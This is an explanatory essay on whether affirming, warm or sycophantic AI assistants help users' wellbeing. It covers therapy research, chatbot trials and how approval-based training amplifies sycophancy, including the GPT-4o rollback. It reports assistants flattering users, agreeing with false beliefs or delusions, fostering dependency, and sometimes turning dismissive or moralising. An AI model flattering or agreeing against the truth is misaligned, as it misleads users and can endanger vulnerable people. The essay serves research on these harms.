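If an assistant suggests to a man that he owes his sister an apology, he may go to bed feeling worse than if it had taken his side, but be happier a month later because the two are speaking again. Wellbeing includes both his mood that evening and things that change more slowly, such as loneliness, satisfaction with life, and symptoms of depression or anxiety. A reply can improve one without improving the other, so the timing matters a great deal when researchers ask people how they feel.

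### Reflecting on one's own values

The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from studies of self-affirmation exercises. *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined 129 tests from 67 articles on the general population. The exercises improved people's view of themselves by 0.32, general wellbeing by 0.29 and social wellbeing by 0.26, and reduced psychological barriers, such as anxiety, by 0.22. If these figures are in standard deviations, the typical person who did an exercise had higher general wellbeing than about 61 per cent of those who didn't.

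The benefits also lasted. The effect on psychological barriers was larger at a later follow-up than immediately after the exercise, which a passing good mood can't explain. Adults' views of themselves improved more than adolescents' did.

The true effects may be smaller. If missing studies have inflated them as much as they inflated Niveau and colleagues' average for self-esteem programmes, the true effect on general wellbeing is about 0.22. That would still be a good result for a short exercise.

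Higher self-esteem probably accounts for little of the relief. By the same calculation, a rise of 0.32 in self-esteem would reduce depression by only 0.05, less than a quarter of the 0.22 reduction in psychological barriers in the meta-analysis. The comparison is rough, because a person's view of themselves is broader than self-esteem and psychological barriers are broader than depression. But the result fits Cohen's account that the exercise helps by making a particular threat seem less important.

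The participants in the meta-analysis did the reflecting themselves, and nobody praised them. A woman who writes about why she looks after her elderly father may find a reason to respect herself that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. If an assistant tells her "you're a wonderful daughter", it gives her the conclusion without the reasons, and she may not believe it. The meta-analysis therefore supports having an assistant ask people what matters to them and why, but provides almost no evidence about compliments.

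### Validation of feelings

Therapists have long tried to show acceptance without approving of everything a client does. In the 1950s the psychologist Carl Rogers argued that clients need "unconditional positive regard", meaning the therapist accepts them as people whatever they say or feel. Brummelman and Sedikides give parents similar advice.

Marsha Linehan, who developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people at high risk of suicide, gave validation a more precise role. As Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *The who and what of validation*, summarise her definition, a therapist who validates a response communicates that it makes sense in the client's life or situation. Linehan described six levels:

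1. Listening attentively.
2. Reflecting back accurately what the client said.
3. Putting into words what the client has left unsaid.
4. Explaining the reaction by the client's history.
5. Explaining it by the present situation, as one that would affect most people.
6. Being genuine, which means treating the client as an equal and not as someone fragile.

Suppose a client panics when her manager asks to see her. At the fourth level, the therapist might point out that her last manager dismissed her without warning. At the fifth, he might say that most people would be nervous before an unexplained meeting. He doesn't say in either reply that she is about to lose her job or that she should stay at home. Linehan's therapy also balances validation with work on changing behaviour, so he would then help her attend the meeting. An assistant can easily write a fifth-level reply, but it needs to know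 her history to write a fourth-level one. It is hard to say what the sixth level would mean for a machine.

#### What the experiments compared

In experiments, people usually feel better after a validating reply than after a dismissive one. Kuo and colleagues describe a study in which patients with back pain became less frustrated and angry when their interviewer validated them, and more so when the interviewer invalidated them. Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti had students do stressful maths problems and gave them either validating or invalidating feedback. Invalidating feedback increased the students' negative feelings and raised their heart rate. With validating feedback their heart rate fell, but their negative feelings didn't change significantly.

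Howard and Cheavens ran three experiments on anger. According to Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive*, participants wrote about a time they had been intensely angry and then described it to a researcher. The researcher either dismissed the anger or validated it with remarks such as "Of course you'd be angry about that". Participants' positive mood dropped less if the researcher validated their anger. Validation thus protected their mood while they talked about something painful, rather than making them happier than they had been beforehand.

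A study that compares only validation and dismissal can't show whether validation helps or dismissal hurts. One study that Kuo and colleagues describe also included neutral replies. People who received validation did no better than those who received neutral replies, but dismissal raised heart rate. If that result is typical, avoiding "you're overreacting" matters more for an assistant than adding "your feelings are completely valid" to every reply.

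Validation may also help with some feelings more than others. Kuo and colleagues asked 126 students to imagine a humiliating job interview or a mother's disappointment with their exam marks. A computer then told them that either 90 or 10 per cent of others had reported the same main emotion. When that emotion was shame or sadness, the 90 per cent message improved mood more in students who had trouble managing their emotions than in other students. When it was fear, the message helped them less than it helped other students, though the researchers had expected it to help them more. Perhaps frightened people who hear that most others are frightened too conclude that there is something to fear.

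These findings are tentative because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. But the study is unusually relevant to AI because the validation was a written message from a computer. It also isolates one part of validation, telling people that a feeling is common, which an assistant could often do truthfully.

All these experiments measured feelings or bodily reactions during a session or shortly afterwards. Longer trials are needed to find out whether regular validation improves someone's life over months.

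### Weeks of talking to an AI

Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial is the closest test of affirmation itself, because the affirming and neutral AIs had the same instructions on tone and differed only in how they responded to the user's views. Other trials tested warmth, support or advice, which only partly overlap with affirmation.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what they call relationship-seeking AI, which jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, gradually tells the user more about itself and acts as if it cares about the relationship. This is different from affirming the user, since a relationship-seeking AI could still tell a user that he treated his sister badly, and a cold, formal AI could endorse everything he did.

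The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about government policy. The adjustment also raised the model's sycophancy score on a standard test, from 37 per cent at the coldest setting tested to 89 per cent at the warmest. The trial used a narrower range of settings, but participants with the warmer versions probably received more agreement as well as more warmth.

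Two other trials tested support and advice from chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks chatting with a chatbot called "Sam", texting another student they didn't know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which 2,302 participants each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. They discussed their health, career or relationships or, for comparison, their hobbies.

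| Trial | Comparison | Straight after a conversation | At the end of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming AI against neutral AI | Felt better | No difference in emotional wellbeing |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking AI against relationship-avoiding AI | Mood 2.5 points higher out of 100 | Emotional health −0.00 SD; social health 0.04 SD (not significant) |
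| UBC | Supportive chatbot against journal | Less negative mood | No difference in loneliness |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice against talk about hobbies | Wellbeing slightly lower | No difference after two to three weeks |

In the first three trials, people felt better after talking to the warmer or more supportive AI, but this didn't lead to better wellbeing. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the improvement in mood also shrank over the month. The trial's 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05, so any advantage of the warm versions over the cold ones was much smaller than the 0.29 for self-affirmation exercises.

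However, these comparisons were between different AIs, which might have helped or harmed people equally. Kirk and colleagues had a separate group who talked to the AI only once. People who discussed personal matters for a month had no better emotional health than that group, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies.

#### When feeling worse is not harm

People who talked about their problems often did slightly worse than people who talked about something else. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month of emotional conversations left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than that of people who debated policy. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, the disadvantage appeared immediately but didn't last.

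The topic may explain this better than the AI does. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes discussing her debts will probably feel worse than someone who has talked about gardening, even if her adviser was excellent. If she then opens the letters from the bank, the unpleasant conversation was worth having. About 75 per cent of participants later reported following the AI's advice, and they reported higher wellbeing, but so did people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated or optimistic to begin with.

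A pleasant conversation can also leave people wanting more without making them better off. Participants who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when the week's conversations ended and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues consider it an early sign of dependency when people grow sadder about these endings while liking the AI less. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This pattern isn't a clinical addiction, and the estimate rests on small changes in questionnaire answers, but it shows why wanting to return is poor evidence that a conversation did someone good.

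#### Loneliness

The results on loneliness depend on what researchers compare the chatbot with and when they ask. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In the UBC trial, only the students who texted another student were less lonely after two weeks, even though the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners.

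The human partners had some advantages over the chatbot, Sam. According to the same review, the pairs of students had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Students could also hope to make a friend, but that is partly the difference being tested, because a fellow student can invite someone to lunch. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, also suggests that people need the chance to support someone else, and the students were more likely to return empathy when it came from a person. This fits sociometer theory, since being useful to someone is a good reason to expect them to value you.

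Li's co-author Dunigan Folk compared chatbots to "social junk food" in an interview with 404 Media. The comparison fits a student who chats with an AI instead of joining his flatmates for dinner, but it fits less well for a housebound widower who has nobody to eat with. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, says AI companions could help more isolated people, such as the elderly. The trial can't show whether she is right because its participants were first-year students.

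Longer use raises the concern that AI might replace human company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with 981 people. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less, even after the researchers controlled for where they had started. But the participants chose how long to chat, so some may have chatted more because their month was going badly. Loneliness fell slightly across the trial as a whole, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the fall could be due to the time of year.

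The trial did randomly assign the chatbot's style. Some people spoke to one with a professional manner and others to one that was more expressive and emotionally engaging. Neither voice was clearly better than the other at reducing loneliness, and both did slightly better than text. So this trial also gives little reason to think that a more emotional style makes people less lonely.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. People who were still using the chatbots heavily at the end had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the results can't show whether chatbots replaced time with people. A man whose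 friends have moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and then turn to a chatbot. Heavier use at the start didn't directly predict wellbeing a year later. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and nobody knows how the rest were doing.

### An app that sets people tasks

A trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, had better results. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave the app to about half of 486 American students for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the student is feeling, discusses it briefly, and then suggests an activity, such as listing three good things about the day, walking in nature or complimenting somebody.

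By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others (d = 0.33). They also had a stronger sense of belonging, and their loneliness fell more. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings didn't change significantly. Few of the students were ill at the start, so the clinical measures may have had little room to improve.

The results call for caution, partly because two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and another owns shares in it. The students on the waiting list had nothing in place of the app, and Niveau and colleagues found that such comparisons give larger effects than comparisons with a placebo. Many of the significant results were only just significant. A fairer test would give the control group an equally friendly chatbot that didn't suggest any activities.

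If the benefit is real, the activities could plausibly explain it. A student who compliments a classmate may get a smile, a conversation and perhaps a friendship, which can continue after she closes the app. The chatbot is directing approval towards other people as well as the user. Its activities resemble the self-affirmation exercise more than flattery, because the user does something that could plausibly make her feel better about her life.

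### What companion users report

Many people who use AI companions describe much larger benefits than the trials found. *Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026) reports what 20 users said they get from their companions. One used hers at two in the morning to work through anxieties that she felt were too repetitive to bring to friends. An autistic participant felt safer sharing things with an AI because people judged him for oversharing. A third said that AI "could pull me out of dark spaces that nothing else could".

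Some users also report more confidence. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Participants said these relationships had improved their wellbeing, reduced symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills. Some had become confident enough to wait for a partner who would treat them well. Defenders of affirmation hope for something close to this, because someone who has come to expect kindness may refuse to put up with a cruel partner.

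But in the same interviews, participants also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit and said they had become less interested in dating people. Higher standards for partners can protect someone from a bad relationship, but they can also rule out every human partner, because no person is patient and available at all hours.

We should take these accounts seriously, because interviews can reveal benefits that a questionnaire about general wellbeing doesn't measure, such as getting through one terrible night. They also show what users are comparing the AI with. For the person awake at two in the morning, the alternative was often nobody. A trial that compares a warm AI with a neutral one doesn't measure the benefit of having an AI to talk to at that hour, because both groups have one.

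But interviews can't show how often such benefits occur or whether the companion caused them. Someone who starts using a companion after a divorce would probably have felt better a year later anyway. Eom and Renner recruited through Reddit forums for companion users, which people who got nothing from a companion are unlikely to read. Chen and Hiniker's group is more varied in this respect, since six of the 16 relationships had ended. Users also can't know how they would have felt without the companion, and Baumeister and colleagues' warning about self-reports also applies here.

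Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer one possible explanation for why some users are happy even though the average results are disappointing. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, they interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and concluded that a companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. If hopeful people become more hopeful and despairing people more despairing, the average barely changes.

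Trials could test this, because amplification would spread people's wellbeing further apart even if the average stayed the same. Luettgau and colleagues' trial provides a little evidence against amplification, since 6 to 8 per cent of people developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above the clinical threshold whichever kind of conversation they had. But one conversation with a general-purpose assistant is very different from months of romance, so the question remains open.

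### Harm to vulnerable users

The most serious reports concern a small number of people in crisis. Pang and colleagues describe a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of growing dependence on a chatbot, and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after months of romantic conversations on Character.AI. Setzer's family sued the company in October 2024. Such cases do not prove that the consequences can be severe, although Pang and colleagues write that they do. The family's claims in the lawsuit are allegations, and a death that follows heavy chatbot use may have had other causes, including the distress that led the person to the chatbot. The cases are still a strong reason to investigate, because the alleged harm is irreversible.

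Affirmation could plausibly make a crisis worse by confirming a false belief. Suppose a man becomes convinced that his neighbours are spying on him through the walls. An assistant that replies "you're right to be suspicious, and you've noticed what others miss" agrees with the delusion and praises him for having it. He may then bring more evidence, get more agreement and stop listening to his wife, who doesn't believe him. A friend would probably become alarmed and call somebody, but an assistant that only agrees would not intervene.

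Validating feelings needn't do this. The assistant could write, "It must be frightening to feel watched in your own home", then ask whether he has been sleeping and whether someone he trusts could come over. It would be acknowledging that his fear is understandable without agreeing that the spying is real. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because a man looking for confirmation can read sympathy as agreement, just as Cheng and colleagues' participants often read neutral replies as approval.

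Flattery could also make bad advice more dangerous. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the AI's advice when it had flattered them more. This is only a correlation, and people who invite flattery may also be more willing to take advice. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one.

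Losing a source of affirmation can hurt people too. When the companion app Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users described grief like that of losing a human partner, and moderators of its Reddit forum posted suicide hotline numbers. Making an assistant less affectionate, even for good reasons, may therefore distress the people who depend on it most. A gradual change with some warning would probably be kinder.

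Trials that find no average effect provide very little evidence about rare harms. Suppose constant agreement causes a crisis in one user in 10,000. A trial that gives 1,000 people an affirming assistant has about a 90 per cent chance of including no such case, but there would be 10,000 cases among 100 million users. Researchers also have good ethical reasons to exclude people in crisis, so trials are likely to leave out the people most at risk of harm.

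Doctors' reports and chat logs can reveal these cases, but they can't show how many would have happened anyway. People with psychosis believed that radio and television contained hidden messages long before chatbots existed. A company releasing a less sycophantic model could get a better estimate by giving it to a random half of its users a few weeks early and comparing how often conversations in each half show signs of delusion or suicidal intent. No user would get a more sycophantic assistant than they already had.

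## What training on user approval rewards

In several of the trials on wellbeing, people felt better straight after talking to a warm or affirming AI but were no better off weeks later. Companies that train assistants on people's ratings usually collect those ratings straight after the reply, before anyone knows its later effects. If people even slightly prefer replies that affirm them, training can give the assistant a strong tendency to affirm them.

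### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference training uses a reward model, which imitates people's choices by giving each reply a score. The difference between two replies' scores predicts how often people would choose one over the other. The assistant then writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose a user shares a mediocre poem. The assistant can offer fair comments, or it can offer the same comments and add that the poem is brilliant. Raters choose the flattering version 55 times out of 100. In the usual model of such choices, the flattering reply (F) then scores higher than the plain one (P) by

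$$r_F - r_P = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 0.20$$

The raters chose the plain reply 45 times out of 100, but the reward model scores the flattering reply higher every time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when training pushes a model towards such scores. In their idealised version of training, the odds of a flattering reply change like this:

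$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta (r_F - r_P)}$$

Here β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the assistant flattered in 20 per cent of its replies before training, the formula gives these results:

| β | Flattering replies if 55% of choices favour flattery | Flattering replies if 55% of choices favour the plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
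| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.5% |

Strong training therefore produces an assistant that flatters almost everyone, even though raters prefer flattery only slightly. If they slightly preferred replies without flattery, the same training would remove almost all of it. Real replies also differ in accuracy, length and clarity, and a preference for accuracy can outweigh a preference for praise.

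Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score agreement or correction higher when a user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training on approval can thus make a model less likely to agree with false beliefs on most questions but more likely to do so on a large minority.

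### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. A language model labelled how the two replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs or preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of being chosen. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

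The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The bare corrections gave no reasons, so the persuasive replies may have scored higher more because they explained than because they agreed. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the persuasive replies, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored below them 45 per cent of the time. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with this reward model, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that stage, so ratings can't be the only cause.

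A newer paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreeable replies. It examined three sets of ratings and separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. The last column of the table shows how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

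| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap when the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People from five countries, recruited for their diverse values | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

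Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, conclude that these data weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. Their best argument is that the preference was often strongest where agreement was correct, such as when a user had a fact right. The small average gap is less reassuring, because the poem example also began with a small preference. They also warn that a model rewarded for agreeing with correct users may learn to agree in general.

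The Chatbot Arena result is the most worrying for people who ask about quarrels. Its voters are ordinary users who judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings reward agreement more than independent people's ratings do, because users who hold a false belief tend to prefer replies that share it. The three datasets support this only weakly, since they also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the replies.

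### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

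OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. But they hadn't been explicitly asked to check for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI put more weight on the users' reaction than on the experts' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

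The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown OpenAI that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then said it would block a release over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even if trial users liked the model. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers, and let volunteers try some updates early. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would help less with the man who shouted at his sister, because he could stay satisfied for years with an assistant that told him he was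 right.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because it had made several changes at once, the contribution of the thumbs-up data is unclear. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a similar effect in 14 models. When they placed a profile of the user directly before the question, unwarranted agreement rose by 7 percentage points without further training.

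In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was less sycophantic. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. The protests show that these users valued GPT-4o, but they don't show that it was good for them. The users may also have missed its humour or familiar style as much as its agreement. A company that judged its models only by user approval would have had to conclude from the protests that it had made its product worse.

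### Does warmth have to bring agreement?

If users mainly missed the warmth, a company might hope to keep it and remove only the sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that the two are hard to separate. They instructed a model to make ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on factual and medical questions.

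The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, and to 12 points when they also expressed an emotion. It was also about 12 points when users said they were sad but stated no belief. These figures are averages, and the article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

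To check that warmth was responsible, the researchers trained some of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports this test on two models, and the published version added GPT-4o, with a similar result. None of these experiments involved user ratings. Training the models to write in a friendlier style was enough to make them agree with more errors, perhaps because models learn from human writing, and people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other.

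Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause. They trained three small models on similar conversations, both with warm replies and with the replies in their original tone. The models trained on the original replies often got worse too. One model's score on general-knowledge questions fell from 49 to 35 per cent after training on the original replies, but only to 44 per cent after training on the warm ones. Some of the decline therefore came from the conversations themselves, which had little in common with the test questions.

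This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the cold models trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and stayed accurate. The models in that study were also much larger and trained on about a tenth as many conversations.

Shi and colleagues then built two versions of training data that resembled the tests. In one, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct for mathematics, firm where a user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the damage disappeared with both versions, but the always-warm version still made all three models less honest. On a test of whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise state as true, their scores fell from 50 to 27 per cent, from 31 to 22 and from 68 to 55. Models trained on the varied replies scored 42, 51 and 62 per cent. These results suggest that warmth causes more of the damage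 than the paper's title implies.

A company can probably avoid part of the effect by training a model to be warm when warmth helps and firm when the user is mistaken. But one model with this varied tone still resisted the user's view on only 10 per cent of the sycophancy questions, up from 4 per cent. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they did not test this.

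### How sycophantic are the models of late 2026?

Recent models still give in to pressure from users. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in long conversations where another model played a user who repeated requests, mentioned personal experience and pushed back. In one scenario, a user who is anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. A judge model scored each conversation for sycophancy and, separately, for how well the assistant acknowledged the user's feelings and choices. A single unjustified clause was enough to fail. The researchers tested the models' usual behaviour, then repeated the tests with an instruction to put accuracy first.

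| Model | Sycophantic | Sycophantic, told to put accuracy first | Handled feelings badly | Handled feelings badly, told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 12.8% |

Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They wrote two versions of each and preferred the one that another model had failed. The scores therefore don't mean that Claude Fable 5.1 is sycophantic in half of its ordinary conversations. They also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

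A one-sentence instruction removed most of the sycophancy, so the models were evidently able to give more honest answers but often didn't by default. The same instruction also made them more likely to ignore or mishandle the user's feelings. Anthropic reported a milder version of this trade-off in June 2026. In its own tests, Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A company that tracked only sycophancy would see both changes only as improvements, whereas users' ratings would probably reveal that the models had become colder.

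### What a rating can measure

Self-esteem programmes were popular in schools, but this was weak evidence that they helped pupils, because a pupil who enjoys a lesson doesn't know what marks she would have got without it. Similarly, a user who presses thumbs-up doesn't know how well they would have done without the response they liked. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, students made almost no progress with the agreeable chatbot and still rated it just as helpful as the one that corrected them.

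Ratings can also do more damage in AI training than they did in schools. If pupils rate a useless lesson too generously, the school may keep it, but their ratings don't change what the teacher says. Preference training repeatedly adjusts the assistant to raise its ratings, so behavior that pleases raters without helping them becomes more common.

User approval is still a useful signal. Users know what they want better than anyone at the company does. A woman who needs a eulogy by tonight can tell whether a draft sounds like her father, and no expert could judge that for her. Ratings are also immediate and cost little to collect, whereas a trial that follows people for a month is expensive and may be out of date before it ends. Ratings can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users' reactions helped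 expose the problem with its GPT-4o update within two days, after the company's own tests had missed it.

Other judges may not do better than users. Many developers now have AI models rate replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model this way, with criteria that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Emphasising them raised unwarranted agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so other criteria may be safer. But whoever writes the criteria has to decide what is good for users, and a company can get that wrong or decide in its own interest.

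Ratings are easiest to defend when users can check a reply before they judge it, as a programmer can by running the code or a traveller by seeing whether the hotel exists. They are hardest to defend when people ask because they can't judge for themselves, as with a first novel or a family quarrel. The man who shouted at his sister knows he wants the quarrel to end, but when he presses thumbs-up he doesn't yet know whether the reply will help.

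## Training targets the evidence would support

The man who shouted at his sister can rate a reply immediately, but a company that wants to benefit him could train its assistant on a different measure. A good training target rises when users are better off, and the company can measure it soon enough to use it. It should also be hard to raise without helping anyone, because training pushes a model towards whatever increases it.

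| Possible target | Does it track benefit? | Can a company measure it? | How a model could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | Well if users can check the reply, badly if they can't | Very easily | Flatter and agree |
| Self-esteem score | Weakly | Easily, with a questionnaire | Tell users they are better than other people |
| Mood after a chat | Only for a short time | Easily | Avoid unpleasant subjects |
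| Accuracy of self-assessment | Fairly well, for decisions that depend on it | With some effort, using independent judges | Tell everyone their work is average |
| Skill without the assistant | Well, if the user wants to learn | With some effort, using a later test | Teach only what the test covers |
| Conduct toward others | Well, especially for the other people | With difficulty, because someone else has to report it | Tell everyone to apologise |
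| Wellbeing weeks later | Most directly | Slowly and imprecisely | Influence how users answer the survey |

Self-esteem is a poor target even if Orth and Robins are right about its benefits, because those benefits are small and a model could raise self-esteem scores by encouraging narcissism. A fall in self-esteem can also be appropriate. If the man realises that he frightened his sister, he should probably think a little less of himself that evening. Mood has a similar problem, since a model trained to improve it could score well by steering people away from talking about their debts.

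The accuracy of users' self-assessments is a more promising target. A company could ask users to rate their own work out of 10 before and after talking to the assistant, and compare those ratings with independent judges' ratings. If a novelist first gives her draft 9, the judges give it 5, and she gives it 6 after talking to the assistant, her error has fallen from 4 points to 1. The assistant would also score well for persuading a user that a draft they underrate is good, so the target isn't biased against affirmation.

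An assistant could lower the average error without reading any drafts, though. Suppose the judges give equal numbers of drafts scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and every user rates their own draft 3 points too high. If the assistant tells every user their draft is a 5 and they believe it, the average error falls from 3 points to 1.2. A better test is whether users can pick the stronger of two drafts they wrote, because giving every draft the same score wouldn't help them do that.

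Skill without the assistant is a suitable target for a student preparing for an exam, but many people just want a job done. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's assistant should behave, and Anthropic also uses it in training. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection" and points out that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Teaching that person anyway would be paternalistic. The assistant could ask about the user's purpose or infer it from the request.

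How users treat other people matters because none of the other targets includes the effect on the sister. But she hasn't agreed to take part, and a company shouldn't contact her about a private conversation. It could instead recruit pairs of volunteers and ask each how the other treats them. Independent judges could then decide who was at fault, as in the trial proposed earlier for quarrels.

### Scoring the parts of a reply

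Most of the better targets depend on what happens after the conversation, but training requires scoring replies without waiting for those outcomes. Raters could separately score the parts of a reply that the evidence suggests matter. Nobody has shown that training on the scheme proposed below makes users better off.

| Part | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging feelings | Ignores or dismisses a feeling the user expressed | Uses a stock phrase | Shows why the feeling makes sense in this situation |
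| Judging the work or action | Wrong about something important | Broadly right but vague | Right about the main points, and clear about what is uncertain |
| Praise | False or inflated, or missing where it would be useful | True but general | True, specific and useful to know |
| Next step | None, or a harmful one | Sensible but vague | Something the user can do soon to fix or test the main problem |

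The score is the average of the parts that apply. Someone who asks for a train time doesn't need sympathy, and a bad essay may contain nothing worth praising. If raters gave points for sympathy and praise every time, the model would learn to add both to every reply, and users would learn nothing from them.

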